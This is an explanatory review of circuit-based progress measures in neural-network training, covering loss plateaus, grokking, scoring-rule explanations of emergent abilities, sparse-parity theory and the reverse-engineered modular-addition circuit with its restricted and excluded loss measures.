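# Circuit-based progress measures: detecting learning inside a neural network before its behaviour changes

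## What a progress measure is and why a loss curve can hide learning

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training starts with random weights and changes them in many small steps, each meant to reduce the network's error on a batch of examples. Researchers track training by plotting the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's predictions are. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct answer, averaged over examples. The training loss covers the examples the network learns from. The held-out loss (also called test or validation loss) covers examples that researchers keep out of training, so it shows whether the network has found a rule that works on new cases or has only memorised the old ones. Researchers also save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment of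 training that they can load and study later.

During training, a network's loss can stay almost level for thousands of steps, called a loss plateau, and then fall quickly as the network gains a new ability. In several small networks, researchers have found that the mechanism behind the new ability was already growing during the plateau. A progress measure is a number, computed from the inside of the network at each checkpoint, that tracks this growth before the behaviour changes. Researchers introduced the idea in 2022 on toy problems in logic and arithmetic, and have since applied it to language models. A developer who only tests behaviour finds out about a hazardous ability once the model has it, but a progress measure could give earlier warning. The main open question is whether progress measures can do this or can only explain a change after it has happened.

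### Looking inside a network

Many of the networks in this literature are transformers, the design behind present-day language models. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). It keeps a list of numbers for each position, and every layer updates these numbers by adding to them. Attention heads move information from earlier positions to the current one, based on how much weight each head gives each earlier token. The final layer, or readout, turns the internal features into predictions.

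A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, defines it as a subgraph of the network's computational graph, in which the nodes are components or features and the edges are flows of information between them. The standard check on a proposed circuit is ablation, which means removing or overwriting a component to see what depends on it. A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if removing it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if it still produces the behaviour when everything outside it is overwritten with activity from a corrupted input. Few circuits are small and also pass both tests. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

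Linear probes take less work than circuit-based measures but provide weaker evidence. A linear probe is a linear model trained to predict some quantity from a network's activations. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) describes an experiment with such probes at successive checkpoints on eight tasks. For every task and model size, the probe could extract the correct output at checkpoints where the network could not yet produce it. But the probe is a trained classifier with some capacity of its own. Its success shows that the information is present in the activations, but doesn't show whether the network uses it.

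### Grokking and other flat curves

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known case of delayed learning. Its authors trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of a table. In their most dramatic run, the table was division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96. The network trained on half of the entries. Each number was shown as an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn what a symbol meant only from the equations that contained it. Accuracy on the training half was close to perfect before step 1,000. Accuracy on the other half barely moved until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. Power and colleagues used the word "grokking" for this sharp rise in accuracy on unseen examples long after the network has fitted its training examples.

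The held-out loss in that run rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it began to fall. For most of the wait, the network was getting worse on new cases by the usual measure, and anyone judging by the two curves would have had good reason to stop training.

The length of the delay depends heavily on the set-up. For a different table, built from the permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that when the network saw 25–30% of the entries, removing a further 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With plenty of data, the training and held-out curves mostly moved together. Power and colleagues also chose the settings of the division run to bring out the delay, and left out weight decay, a standard method of keeping weights small that helped their networks generalise from less data. Grokking is typical of training sets close to the smallest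 from which a network can generalise, and Barez and colleagues note that researchers have seen it almost exclusively in closed domains of this sort. No study so far has shown that the quantitative results on grokking carry over to the training of large language models.

The loss can also plateau before the network has fitted anything. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on fresh random examples at every step, so there was no fixed training set to memorise and no gap between training and held-out performance. The loss stayed flat for most of the run and then dropped, although the relevant weights had been growing steadily throughout. In grokking, by contrast, the network has already memorised its training set, and a general solution develops alongside the memorised one. With fresh data, the network has only a partial solution during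 the plateau, still too weak to improve its predictions. When Barak and colleagues used a small fixed sample for the same task, they saw grokking instead.

A language model's loss can also hide learning because it averages over many different predictions. An ability that matters for only a few of them can appear abruptly while the average keeps falling smoothly. A large transition shows up as a bump in the curve, but most are too small to produce one, so Barez and colleagues warn against reading a smooth loss curve as evidence that nothing has changed.

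### When the scoring rule makes the jump

Some sudden improvements come from how researchers score a model's answers, and this simpler explanation should be ruled out before examining the network's internals. The debate started with model size, not training time. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) used the word "emergent" for abilities that are absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, and so can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring method explains many of these jumps.

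They assume that the loss per token falls smoothly as models grow, for instance as a power law, (N/c)^α, where N is the number of weights, c is a positive constant and α is negative. The probability p of getting a single token right is then exp(−loss), which rises smoothly too. If an answer of L tokens counts as correct only when every token is right, and errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is roughly p^L. When L is large, a gradual rise in p produces a steep rise in that chance.

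For a ten-token answer the figures are these:

| Accuracy per token | Loss per token | Expected wrong tokens out of ten | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

Accuracy per token rises by 0.30 between the first row and the second, and by only half as much between the second and the third, yet the all-or-nothing score rises by about 0.11 in the first step and 0.49 in the second. A small test can also make a model appear to have no ability. On 200 questions, a model with a 0.001 chance of answering each one correctly will most likely score zero.

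A pass mark has the same effect, more starkly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states as a proposition that if a benchmark reports 1 when an underlying score is above a threshold and 0 otherwise, the reported result jumps when the score crosses the threshold, however gradually the score has risen. Neither effect depends on model size, so both apply equally to a single network during training.

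Schaeffer and colleagues tested their account on GPT-3 family models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same outputs by counting wrong tokens instead of fully correct answers, the jumps turned into steady improvement. With larger test sets, even the smallest models scored above chance on the original measure. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities others had reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. They acknowledge that the independence assumption is false, but the curves it gives have the right shape. They do not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

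The argument assumes, however, that the loss falls steadily. In grokking and in Barak and colleagues' experiments, the loss itself changes suddenly. The loss is already a continuous score with no pass mark, as Schaeffer and colleagues recommend, yet plotting it still shows the jump.

Something similar can happen to particular skills in language models. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, and scored them by accuracy, by the probability of the correct choice and by the Brier score, a squared error on the probabilities. All three measures began to improve only once the overall loss had dropped below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, concludes that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but not others, which seems right.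 Choosing a better score is a necessary first check, but it cannot settle what changed inside the network. According to *Learning to Read Out* (2026), even a continuous score can rise either because the internal features have improved or because the readout has become better at using them.

### Three conditions

*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the definition that most later work builds on. A progress measure must meet three conditions, each requiring its own kind of evidence: it comes before the transition in behaviour, is causally linked to it, and varies more smoothly than the behaviour does.

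To check timing, the researcher computes the measure at every checkpoint and compares the step at which it starts to move with the onset, the first step at which the capability passes a fixed behavioural threshold. The comparison depends heavily on keeping that threshold fixed. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, first placed the onset at 50% of each run's own maximum, but a single outlier late in one run made that definition unreliable, so he replaced it with an absolute threshold. Widely spaced checkpoints can also hide which came first, the movement in the measure or the onset.

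To check whether a measure changes more smoothly than the behaviour, one can calculate the largest change between neighbouring checkpoints as a share of the total change for each. A smoother measure is weak evidence on its own, because a change of scale can produce it. For example, the logarithm of a probability may climb steadily while the probability stays near zero.

The causal condition matters most, because without it the number of training steps would count as a progress measure. That number rises smoothly before every transition but explains none of them. Nanda and colleagues relied on ablation to test for a causal link. Deleting the few frequencies that their measures track reduced a trained modular-addition network to chance performance, while deleting all the others slightly improved it. This test shows what the finished network depends on, but not that the circuit's growth produced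 the ability. To show that, a researcher has to intervene during training and see whether the ability appears earlier or later. Barez and colleagues cite one such result from language models, in which suppressing an attention pattern that follows grammatical structure delayed the grammatical ability that normally comes after it.

The meaning of "progress measure" has shifted slightly over the years. Barak and colleagues used the term for any function of the weights that predicts how much longer the network needs to succeed. The 2026 review defines it as a scalar computed from the model's internals that varies continuously as a mechanism forms, and can therefore track the mechanism before the behaviour it supports changes. Under this newer definition, a measure may also predict the remaining time, but it doesn't have to.

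A precursor is a separate component that a capability needs and that forms before the capability appears. The standard example is the previous-token head, an attention head that looks at the token just before the current one. The induction head depends on it to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed. The strength of the induction head is a candidate progress measure for copying. The distinction between a precursor and a progress measure matters in practice because a precursor may be useful for something else, and so may form in a network that never acquires the capability.

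### Explaining, detecting and forecasting

Researchers use these measures to explain, detect or forecast a transition. To explain one, they wait until training is over, work out the finished circuit, and compute its strength at each saved checkpoint. To detect one, they recognise during training that a change has already begun. To forecast one, they predict when it will begin. Explanation is much the easiest, because the researcher already knows that a circuit formed and which one to look for. Nanda and colleagues said explicitly that their measures went no further than explanation, and that they had no general way to predict when the transition would happen.

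Howe proposes rules for scoring a forecast. A method monitors a training run and may raise one alarm. Its lead time is the number of steps from the alarm to the capability's onset. An alarm after onset gets no credit, and raising no alarm in a run where the capability appears counts as a miss. Any claim of accuracy has to include lead time, because a method can rank runs perfectly from earliest onset to latest just by detecting each change as it happens.

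Testing a progress measure for false alarms requires runs in which the capability never appears. A run that stopped too early is a poor test, because the capability may already have been forming, in which case the alarm was justified. Howe therefore also builds capability-blocked runs, in which the capability cannot form, for example by removing from the training data every repetition from which a network could learn to copy.

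Little of the existing evidence would pass such a test. Barez and colleagues judge that nearly all demonstrations of internal change leading to behavioural change are retrospective, and that early-warning signals need to be tested on training runs whose outcome is not yet known. Howe has run such tests on small transformers learning artificial languages, with the forecasting rule fixed beforehand.

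## Sparse parity: steady weight growth during a flat loss

Barak and colleagues developed their idea of a progress measure on sparse parity, a task whose difficulty theorists had already established. Each example is a string of n random bits, written as +1 or −1. The label is the product of k of those bits, so flipping any one of the k bits flips the label. The network has to find the k relevant bits from examples alone. With n = 50 and k = 3, the label might be the product of bits 4, 17 and 32, and the other 47 bits would not affect it.

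### Why a partly correct guess earns nothing

Suppose the label is the product of bits 4, 17 and 32, and a learner gets two of the three right by guessing bits 4, 17 and 20. The guess agrees with the label when their product is +1. Bits 4 and 17 appear twice in that product and cancel, because the square of +1 or −1 is 1. This leaves the product of bits 20 and 32, which is +1 half the time. The guess therefore has 50% accuracy, the same as a guess with no correct bits.

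Let S be a set of bits and χ_S(x) the product of the bits of x in S. Over random inputs, the average of χ_S(x)·χ_S′(x) is 1 if S and S′ are the same set and 0 otherwise. There are 19,600 ways to choose three bits out of 50, and the 19,599 incorrect choices all have an average of 0 with the correct one.

In the statistical-query model, this gives a lower bound on the work needed. The learner asks for the average of some function of the input and the label, rather than seeing individual examples, and receives an answer accurate only to within a tolerance τ. One query can correlate noticeably with only about 1/τ² parities. With T queries, T/τ² must therefore be at least of order n^k, which is hardly better than trying every subset. Ordinary training is subject to the same bound, because each gradient is an average over a batch of examples and carries sampling error.

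A shortage of data does not explain the bound, because about k log n examples are enough to identify the right subset. If every label is correct, Gaussian elimination (the standard method for solving linear equations) finds that subset quickly, but it fails once some labels are wrong. In experiments by Barak and colleagues, the networks still found the relevant bits when 49% of the labels had been flipped at random, so they were not using a disguised form of Gaussian elimination.

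### Random search as a rival explanation

Barak and colleagues tried fifteen robust configurations, including two-layer networks with 10 to 1,000 hidden neurons, single neurons with an oscillating response, and networks that multiply several linear functions together. They set n to 10, 20 or 30 and k to 2, 3 or 4. They also varied the loss function, the distribution of the starting weights, and the batch size, which ranged from 1 to 1,024. For every combination, at least 5 of 25 runs reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps at one or more of four learning rates. A small transformer also learned the task, but needed batches of at least 16 examples and a different optimiser, Adam.

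The number of steps grew roughly as n^(αk) for a small constant α, or n^O(k). This is surprisingly close to the statistical-query bound, given that nothing in the networks or their starting weights favours functions of only a few bits. The scaling held on small problems, but the exponent was larger on bigger problems with a constant learning rate.

Nearly all the training curves had a long plateau followed by a sharp drop. Random search would produce the same shape, with the weights wandering until they happened to land on the right bits. This explanation is one version of the view that a circuit forms in a single rare joint event. If it were correct, there would be no progress to measure during the plateau, because a network late in the plateau would be no closer to success than one at the start.

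If training worked by random search, with the same small chance of success at each step, about 7% of runs should finish within a tenth of the median time. Barak and colleagues ran a million trials, which should then have included about 67,000 such early successes, but they found none that finished far ahead of the median. They also restarted training several times from the same starting weights with different random examples. The loss curves and finishing times were very similar, so the timing depended mostly on the starting weights rather than on the random examples.

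If each neuron searches independently, a network with r hidden neurons should search about r times as fast. Barak and colleagues also tested this by increasing the width from one neuron to three million on problems with k = 3 and n between 30 and 50, with 1,000 runs per setting. Finishing times levelled off as width grew, and the main benefit of extra neurons was that fewer runs took exceptionally long.

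This last result depends on having unlimited fresh data. In *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) gave networks a fixed set of examples and starting weights that were mostly zero. Width then did work as a parallel search, because a wider network was more likely to contain a neuron that started in a good position by chance, so it needed fewer examples. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) argues that the diversity of the functions the neurons compute is what matters, not the number of neurons as such. Neither finding shows that random search explains the plateau, because the chance is in the starting weights and a well-placed neuron still has to learn.

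### The signal in the first gradient

If training isn't a random search, the gradient must contain some information about the relevant bits even while accuracy is at chance. Barak and colleagues show where it comes from with a single neuron that outputs max(0, w·x), a ReLU unit, and has all n weights equal to 1. The loss in this example is −y times the output, where y is the label, so it falls as the output and the label agree more. The output responds to a small change in weight w_i at the rate x_i if the inputs sum to a positive number, and not at all otherwise. The average gradient for w_i is therefore

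−E[ y · x_i · 1(x₁ + … + x_n > 0) ],

where E is the average over random inputs and the last factor is 1 when the sum is positive and 0 when it isn't.

The label y is the product of the k relevant bits. Multiplying y by x_i cancels bit i if it is relevant, leaving a product of k − 1 bits, and adds it if it is irrelevant, giving a product of k + 1 bits. The gradient at a relevant weight thus measures how strongly a majority vote of all the bits correlates with a product of k − 1 bits, and the gradient at an irrelevant weight measures how strongly it correlates with a product of k + 1 bits. The majority vote correlates more strongly with the shorter product.

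These correlations are called Fourier coefficients, and the difference in size is the Fourier gap. A function has a gap of γ at S if its correlation with every product of k − 1 bits from S is at least γ larger in absolute value than its correlation with every product of all the bits in S and one extra bit.

For the majority vote with n = 51 and k = 4, the paper's formulas give an average gradient of size 0.00115 at a relevant weight and 0.00007 at an irrelevant one, a ratio of about 16. A single example contributes −1, 0 or +1 to the gradient, so it takes an average over almost 400,000 examples to bring the sampling error down to the size of the signal. In general the gap shrinks as n^(−(k−1)/2), and about n^(k−1) examples are enough to identify the relevant bits. The gradient contains information about these bits from the first step, and repeated small updates can accumulate it despite the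 heavy noise. This accumulation does not show in the accuracy of the single neuron, which cannot compute a parity.

The calculation works for even k. For odd k, both relevant coefficients are zero, because a majority vote reverses when every bit flips and so has no correlation with any product of an even number of bits. The neuron then needs a bias term, a constant added to its input, to break the symmetry. The gap is the same size for any starting weights of +1 or −1. For other starting weights, such as uniform or Gaussian ones, no general proof of a gap exists, but Barak and colleagues computed the gaps exactly for small cases and found that an appreciable share were about as large as the majority vote's. In a neuron with a sinusoidal response, the gap also grew during training, which their theory does not explain.

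### Weight movement as a progress measure

The measure that Barak and colleagues propose is the largest distance that any single weight has moved since the start of training:

ρ(t) = max over i of |w_i(t) − w_i(0)|.

In this argument, each weight follows a random walk. Sampling noise alone moves a weight by about σ√t after t steps, where σ is the size of the noise in one step. If the gradient also has a constant bias β, the weight also drifts by βt. The noise is larger at first, but the drift grows faster and catches up after about (σ/β)² steps. Because of the Fourier gap, the relevant weights have a larger bias, so they should eventually move the most.

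Barak and colleagues plotted ρ next to the loss and compared ρ with its values during training on noise. On the real task, ρ rose throughout the plateau, and its path was clearly different from unbiased random walks. In their plots of the individual weights, the loss began to fall only once the relevant weights had grown larger than all the irrelevant ones.

ρ is useful partly because it can be computed without knowing which bits are relevant. But a weight can move a long way for many reasons, so the curve means little without the comparison run on noise. Barak and colleagues did not work out how ρ should change over time or use it to predict when the loss would fall. They used the steady trend in the weights only as evidence against a random search. A random search has no memory, so its current weights could not show how long it had left to run.

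The causal evidence is also less direct than Nanda and colleagues' ablations on modular addition. The weight-movement measure came from a theory of gradients, without reverse engineering a finished network or running ablations. Barak and colleagues do prove that a low-width network cannot fit every sparse parity, even approximately, if only its readout changes, so the hidden weights must move for such a network to succeed. This makes growth in the relevant weights a plausible cause of the later drop in loss, but it doesn't show that the largest movement at a given checkpoint is the one that matters.

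A later experiment suggests that the growth during the plateau is mostly not visible in the network's outputs. *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* (2024) trained a student network on the outputs of a teacher network, using a parity of 6 bits out of 100. The student learned first from a single intermediate checkpoint of the teacher and then from the finished teacher. It reached 100% accuracy only when the intermediate checkpoint came from the teacher's sudden transition. At that point, the teacher's outputs correlated strongly with individual relevant bits, which gave the student a much easier signal to learn from than the parity itself. These correlations faded with further training.

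### A network whose plateau can be calculated

For one idealised network, which Barak and colleagues call the disjoint-PolyNet, the plateau follows from a short calculation. The network divides the input into k equal blocks, computes a weighted sum of the bits in each block, and multiplies the k sums together. The task is slightly easier than general sparse parity because each block contains exactly one relevant bit.

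Take k = 3, with 101 inputs per block, and set every weight to 1 at the start. Use the same loss as before, −y times the output, and follow the exact average gradient in continuous time. For an irrelevant weight, this gradient is zero, because the bits it multiplies don't cancel. For the relevant weight in one block, the gradient pushes it up at a rate equal to the product of the relevant weights in the other two blocks. All three start at the same value and so stay equal. Calling their common value w,

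w′ = w², with w(0) = 1, which gives w(t) = 1/(1 − t).

The relevant weights grow without limit as t approaches 1, while the 100 irrelevant weights in each block stay at 1.

Accuracy depends on how w compares with the irrelevant bits. Their sum in one block is a total of 100 random signs, which is approximately normal with a standard deviation of 10. The sign of the block's sum matches its relevant bit with probability Φ(w/10), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The final answer is right if an even number of blocks are wrong, so the accuracy is

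½ + ½ · (2Φ(w/10) − 1)³.

| Time t | Relevant weight w | Chance that one block is right | Accuracy of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 54% | 50.03% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 58% | 50.2% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 69% | 52.8% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 84% | 66% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 98% | 93% |
| 0.97 | 33 | 99.96% | 99.9% |

By t = 0.8, the relevant weights are five times their starting size, but accuracy has risen by less than three percentage points. It rises another 47 points in the next 0.17 units of time. Accuracy jumps this late and this fast because each relevant weight speeds up the growth of the others, and because the cube keeps accuracy near 50% until every block is fairly reliable.

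The paper's plateau theorem states that, for any k of at least 3, the network's error is at least 49% for a 1 − O(n′^(1−k/2)) share of the total training time, where n′ is the number of inputs per block. This share approaches 1 as the blocks grow, but for k = 3 the remaining share shrinks only as 1/√n′. In the worked example, accuracy reaches 51% at about t = 0.71. With 10,001 inputs per block, it would do so at about t = 0.97.

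In this model, the weights also determine exactly how much time is left before t = 1. Since w = 1/(1 − t), the remaining time is 1/w. Only the relevant weights move, so ρ equals w − 1, and an observer who knew the growth law could calculate the remaining time as 1/(1 + ρ) without knowing which bits matter. At t = 0.5, when accuracy is 50.2%, this correctly gives 0.5. In a real run, sampling noise would make the estimate less accurate, and no such growth law is known for ordinary networks.

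The theorem concerns the error rate, which depends only on the sign of the output. The average loss in this example is −w³, which falls from −1 to −125 by t = 0.8, so this plateau is partly due to how accuracy is scored. Scoring doesn't fully explain the plateau in ordinary networks. Barak and colleagues mostly trained those with the hinge loss, a continuous score that reaches zero once an answer is right by a sufficient margin, and it stayed flat too.

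### How far the theory reaches

Barak and colleagues prove that training succeeds for ordinary two-layer ReLU networks, but under conditions very different from those in their experiments. The proof requires an even number of relevant bits and starting weights that are all +1 or −1, with neurons arranged in pairs whose outputs cancel. It also requires a batch size of order n^k, which for n = 51 and k = 4 is roughly seven million examples per step, ignoring constant factors. In the experiments, networks learned with other starting weights and with batches of a single example.

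The theorem uses a batch so large that sampling error is small and the relevant bits stand out after one step. The proof then freezes the hidden layer and trains only the readout. This shows that the gradient reveals which bits are relevant, but it does not describe the slow accumulation seen over thousands of noisy steps. A second result, for the disjoint-PolyNet, comes closest to a proof of that accumulation. It covers any batch size, with a learning rate that adapts during training, and guarantees success within about n′^(2k−1) steps if the starting weights have favourable signs, which happens half the time.

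Later work has partly closed the gap. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reduced the batch size to about n^(k−1) and the number of steps to about k log n. The method updates each weight by the sign of its gradient and ignores gradients below a threshold, which filters out much of the noise. It still starts from weights of +1 or −1, uses a special activation function (the k-th power) and keeps the readout fixed.

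The choice of starting weights can affect whether a network learns parity efficiently. In *Learning High-Degree Parities*, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) studied the opposite extreme from sparse parity, where all or nearly all of the bits are relevant. They prove that a network starting from random signs can efficiently learn the parity of all the bits, and that adding large enough Gaussian noise to those signs prevents this. Sparse parity is less sensitive to the starting weights in practice, but the result shows that a guarantee for one kind of starting weights may not hold for another.

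Some networks learn the task without a plateau. When Barak and colleagues trained networks of 1,000 hidden neurons with a k-th power activation on large batches, the error fell steadily from the beginning. ReLU networks had a plateau at every batch size. So whether progress is hidden depends on the architecture as well as the task, though Barak and colleagues leave the reason open.

### Proofs for other tasks

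Since 2022, theorists have proved that features can improve during a plateau on tasks other than parity. Kumar (2026), in *Awakening of the Buddha*, considers two-layer ReLU networks whose inputs are normally distributed and whose target depends on only a few unknown directions in the input. The network has to find these directions, just as it has to find the relevant bits in parity. Kumar tracks them with the average gradient outer product, a matrix that records which input directions the network's output responds to, and scores its alignment with the true directions from 0 to 1. The score is based on the worst-recovered direction, so it is high only when all of them have been recovered.

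The theorem also covers whether the improved features would support better predictions, which weight growth alone doesn't show. At two checkpoints, Kumar fits a new readout to the features, under the same limit on its size, and measures the lowest achievable error. The new readout is not used in training. With high probability, alignment rises by at least 0.5 while the loss stays near its starting value of 1, and the error with the new readout falls by more than 0.399. The network's own loss falls later in the same run.

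A refitted readout, like a linear probe, can find information that the network does not use. The theorem also guarantees that the loss later falls, which is some evidence that the network comes to use the information, but the guaranteed fall is tiny. For a target built from a single cubic function, the theorem's constants give less than one part in ten million. The theorem also assumes exact gradients, very small starting weights and a restricted family of targets, and it gives no practical estimate of the width or time required.

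The experiments in the same paper show a larger effect. Kumar trained networks from 50 starting points on one target outside the theorem's scope, a product of two inputs with one passed through a smooth gate. By update 200, the loss was still close to 1, but average alignment had risen from 0.028 to 0.986 and the error with a refitted readout had fallen from 0.829 to 0.455.

Small starting weights can keep the loss flat, because the network's output is tiny while its features turn towards the right directions. *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (Kumar, 2026) describes a different mechanism, using an exact form of the updates in Muon, a recent optimiser. These updates equalise the strength of the gradient in all its directions, so the steps do not shrink as the gradient does, and the weights can keep moving even when the loss has stopped falling. For an infinitely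 wide ReLU network, the paper proves that the features recover the correct directions exactly while the loss remains within 1% of its starting value, and that the loss drops only afterwards.

That paper also includes an intervention during training, which the parity work lacks. In deep networks, freezing all layers except the first kept the loss nearly flat, even as the first layer's alignment improved. Unfreezing the later layers let the loss fall, and freezing them again flattened it. In this set-up, at least, the loss was flat because the rest of the network could not adapt to the better features. However, the approximation that Muon normally uses and the momentum settings tested both disrupted the effect in deep networks.

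All these plateaus come before the network has learned the task. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) proves a similar result for modular addition at a later stage of training. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, its features keep changing while the training loss stays nearly level.

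## Modular addition: measuring a reverse-engineered circuit during training

Barak and colleagues derived their measure for sparse parity from a theory of gradients, but Nanda and colleagues started from a trained network. Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113, where 50 + 80 gives 17, the remainder when 130 is divided by 113. They trained it until it grokked, worked out the algorithm it had learned, and then measured how much of that algorithm was present in each saved checkpoint.

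The transformer has one layer, with four attention heads followed by a block of 512 neurons. It receives each number as an arbitrary symbol and converts it into a list of 128 values, called an embedding. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on about 3,830 (30%) of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. Each training step used all the training pairs, so one step is one epoch. They trained for 40,000 epochs with a weight decay of 1, which at their learning rate shrinks each weight by 0.1% per step. The network soon fitted all the training pairs, but its accuracy on the test pairs stayed low until about epoch 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100%.

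### How the network adds two numbers

The network adds numbers by adding angles. Each number a corresponds to the angle wa on a circle, where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k is the frequency, the number of times the numbers go round the circle between 0 and 113. Adding two angles and ignoring complete turns is equivalent to adding two numbers and ignoring multiples of 113, so the network doesn't have to calculate a remainder.

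For each frequency it uses, the computation has three steps:

1. The embedding converts the inputs a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and neurons combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. The readout gives every possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc), and adds up the scores from all the frequencies.

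The last step is easy for a readout, which only has to take a weighted sum because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants for each c. The second step is harder because it multiplies two values that both depend on the inputs. An attention head can do this because it multiplies the information at a position by the weight it gives that position, both of which depend on the inputs. In this network, two of the four heads computed such products, and the other two mainly made the embeddings larger.

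The trained network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, the number 50 sits at 70.1° and the number 80 at 328.1°. These angles add up to 398.2°, or 38.2° after removing one full turn, which is also the angle of 17. The answer 17 therefore scores exactly 1. The table gives the scores for 17 and three wrong answers, with all five frequencies weighted equally for simplicity.

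| Answer c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

A single frequency separates the answers poorly. At frequency 14, the neighbouring answer 18 scores 0.71, and 25 scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct answer, 17. But only the correct answer scores high at every frequency. When the scores are added across frequencies, 17 gets 5, 18 gets −1.97, and no wrong answer gets more than 2.59.

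### Evidence for the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues found this structure with a Fourier transform, which rewrites any pattern over the numbers 0 to 112 as a sum of waves. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six were strong in the embedding, and later parts of the network used five of those, the key frequencies. Ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency, reproduced the map from neurons to answers almost exactly. Along each of these ten directions, cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)) explained more than 90% of the variance in the neurons' activity. For 433 of the 512 individual neurons, a formula with a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance.

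These are correlations, so Nanda and colleagues also ran ablations. Replacing the 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%. Removing everything except the key frequencies from the output lowered the test loss by 70%, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise. Deleting the ten directions from the neurons' activity raised the loss from about 0.0000002 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 expected from guessing evenly among the 113 answers. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same algorithm with different sets of three or four key frequencies.

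### Restricted and excluded loss

Once the finished circuit is known, researchers can test earlier checkpoints for it. For both main measures, they start by running a checkpoint on all 12,769 pairs, which gives a 113 × 113 table of scores for each possible answer, and rewriting each table as a sum of waves in a and b.

To compute restricted loss, the researcher keeps a constant term and the 20 products of sines and cosines that make up cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) at the five key frequencies, and sets the rest of the output to zero. The loss of this reduced output shows how well the checkpoint would do with the circuit alone. Memorised answers contribute little to the reduced output, because there is no reason for a table of arbitrary answers to line up with those few waves.

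To calculate excluded loss, the researcher instead removes the key frequencies, keeps the rest, and computes the loss on the training pairs only. If the memorised solution is spread evenly over all 12,769 waves, removing 20 of them takes away less than 0.2% of it. Excluded loss is therefore low for a network that has only memorised its training pairs and high for one that answers them with the circuit, whereas training loss is low for both.

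Two simpler measures are the Gini coefficient and the sum of squared weights. Economists use the Gini coefficient to measure income inequality. Here it measures how unevenly strength is distributed over the frequencies, from 0 if all are equally strong to nearly 1 if a few dominate. The sum of squared weights shows how weight decay affects the overall size of the network's weights.

### Three phases of training

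From these measures, Nanda and colleagues divided the run into three phases:

| Measure | Memorisation (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Falls | Flat | Stays low |
| Test loss | High | High and flat | Drops suddenly |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |
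| Gini coefficient | Nearly flat | Rises slowly | Rises sharply |

The sum of squared weights fell smoothly during circuit formation and steeply during cleanup. The training and test losses barely moved for 8,000 epochs while the network was replacing one method of answering the training pairs with another.

Test accuracy jumps only during cleanup because the network's output is the sum of the memorised solution and the circuit. On a training pair, both give the correct answer the highest score, so one can replace the other without changing the network's answer. On an unseen pair, the circuit still scores the correct answer highest, but the memorised solution adds large, more or less arbitrary scores to wrong answers. Suppose the circuit puts the correct answer 6 points ahead of every other candidate, but the memorised solution adds 10 points to one of the others, so the network gets the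 pair wrong. If the circuit's lead grows to 8 points and the memorised solution's contribution shrinks to 7, the network gets it right. The same two quantities matter for every unseen pair, so many answers change from wrong to right within a short time. Consistent with this, accuracy computed from the key frequencies alone improved before the full network's accuracy did.

The last two phases overlap. Restricted loss was still falling during cleanup, so the circuit was getting stronger while the memorised solution was disappearing, and both changes contributed to the jump. Because these losses depend on the complete output, they can't distinguish features that form late from a readout that forms late.

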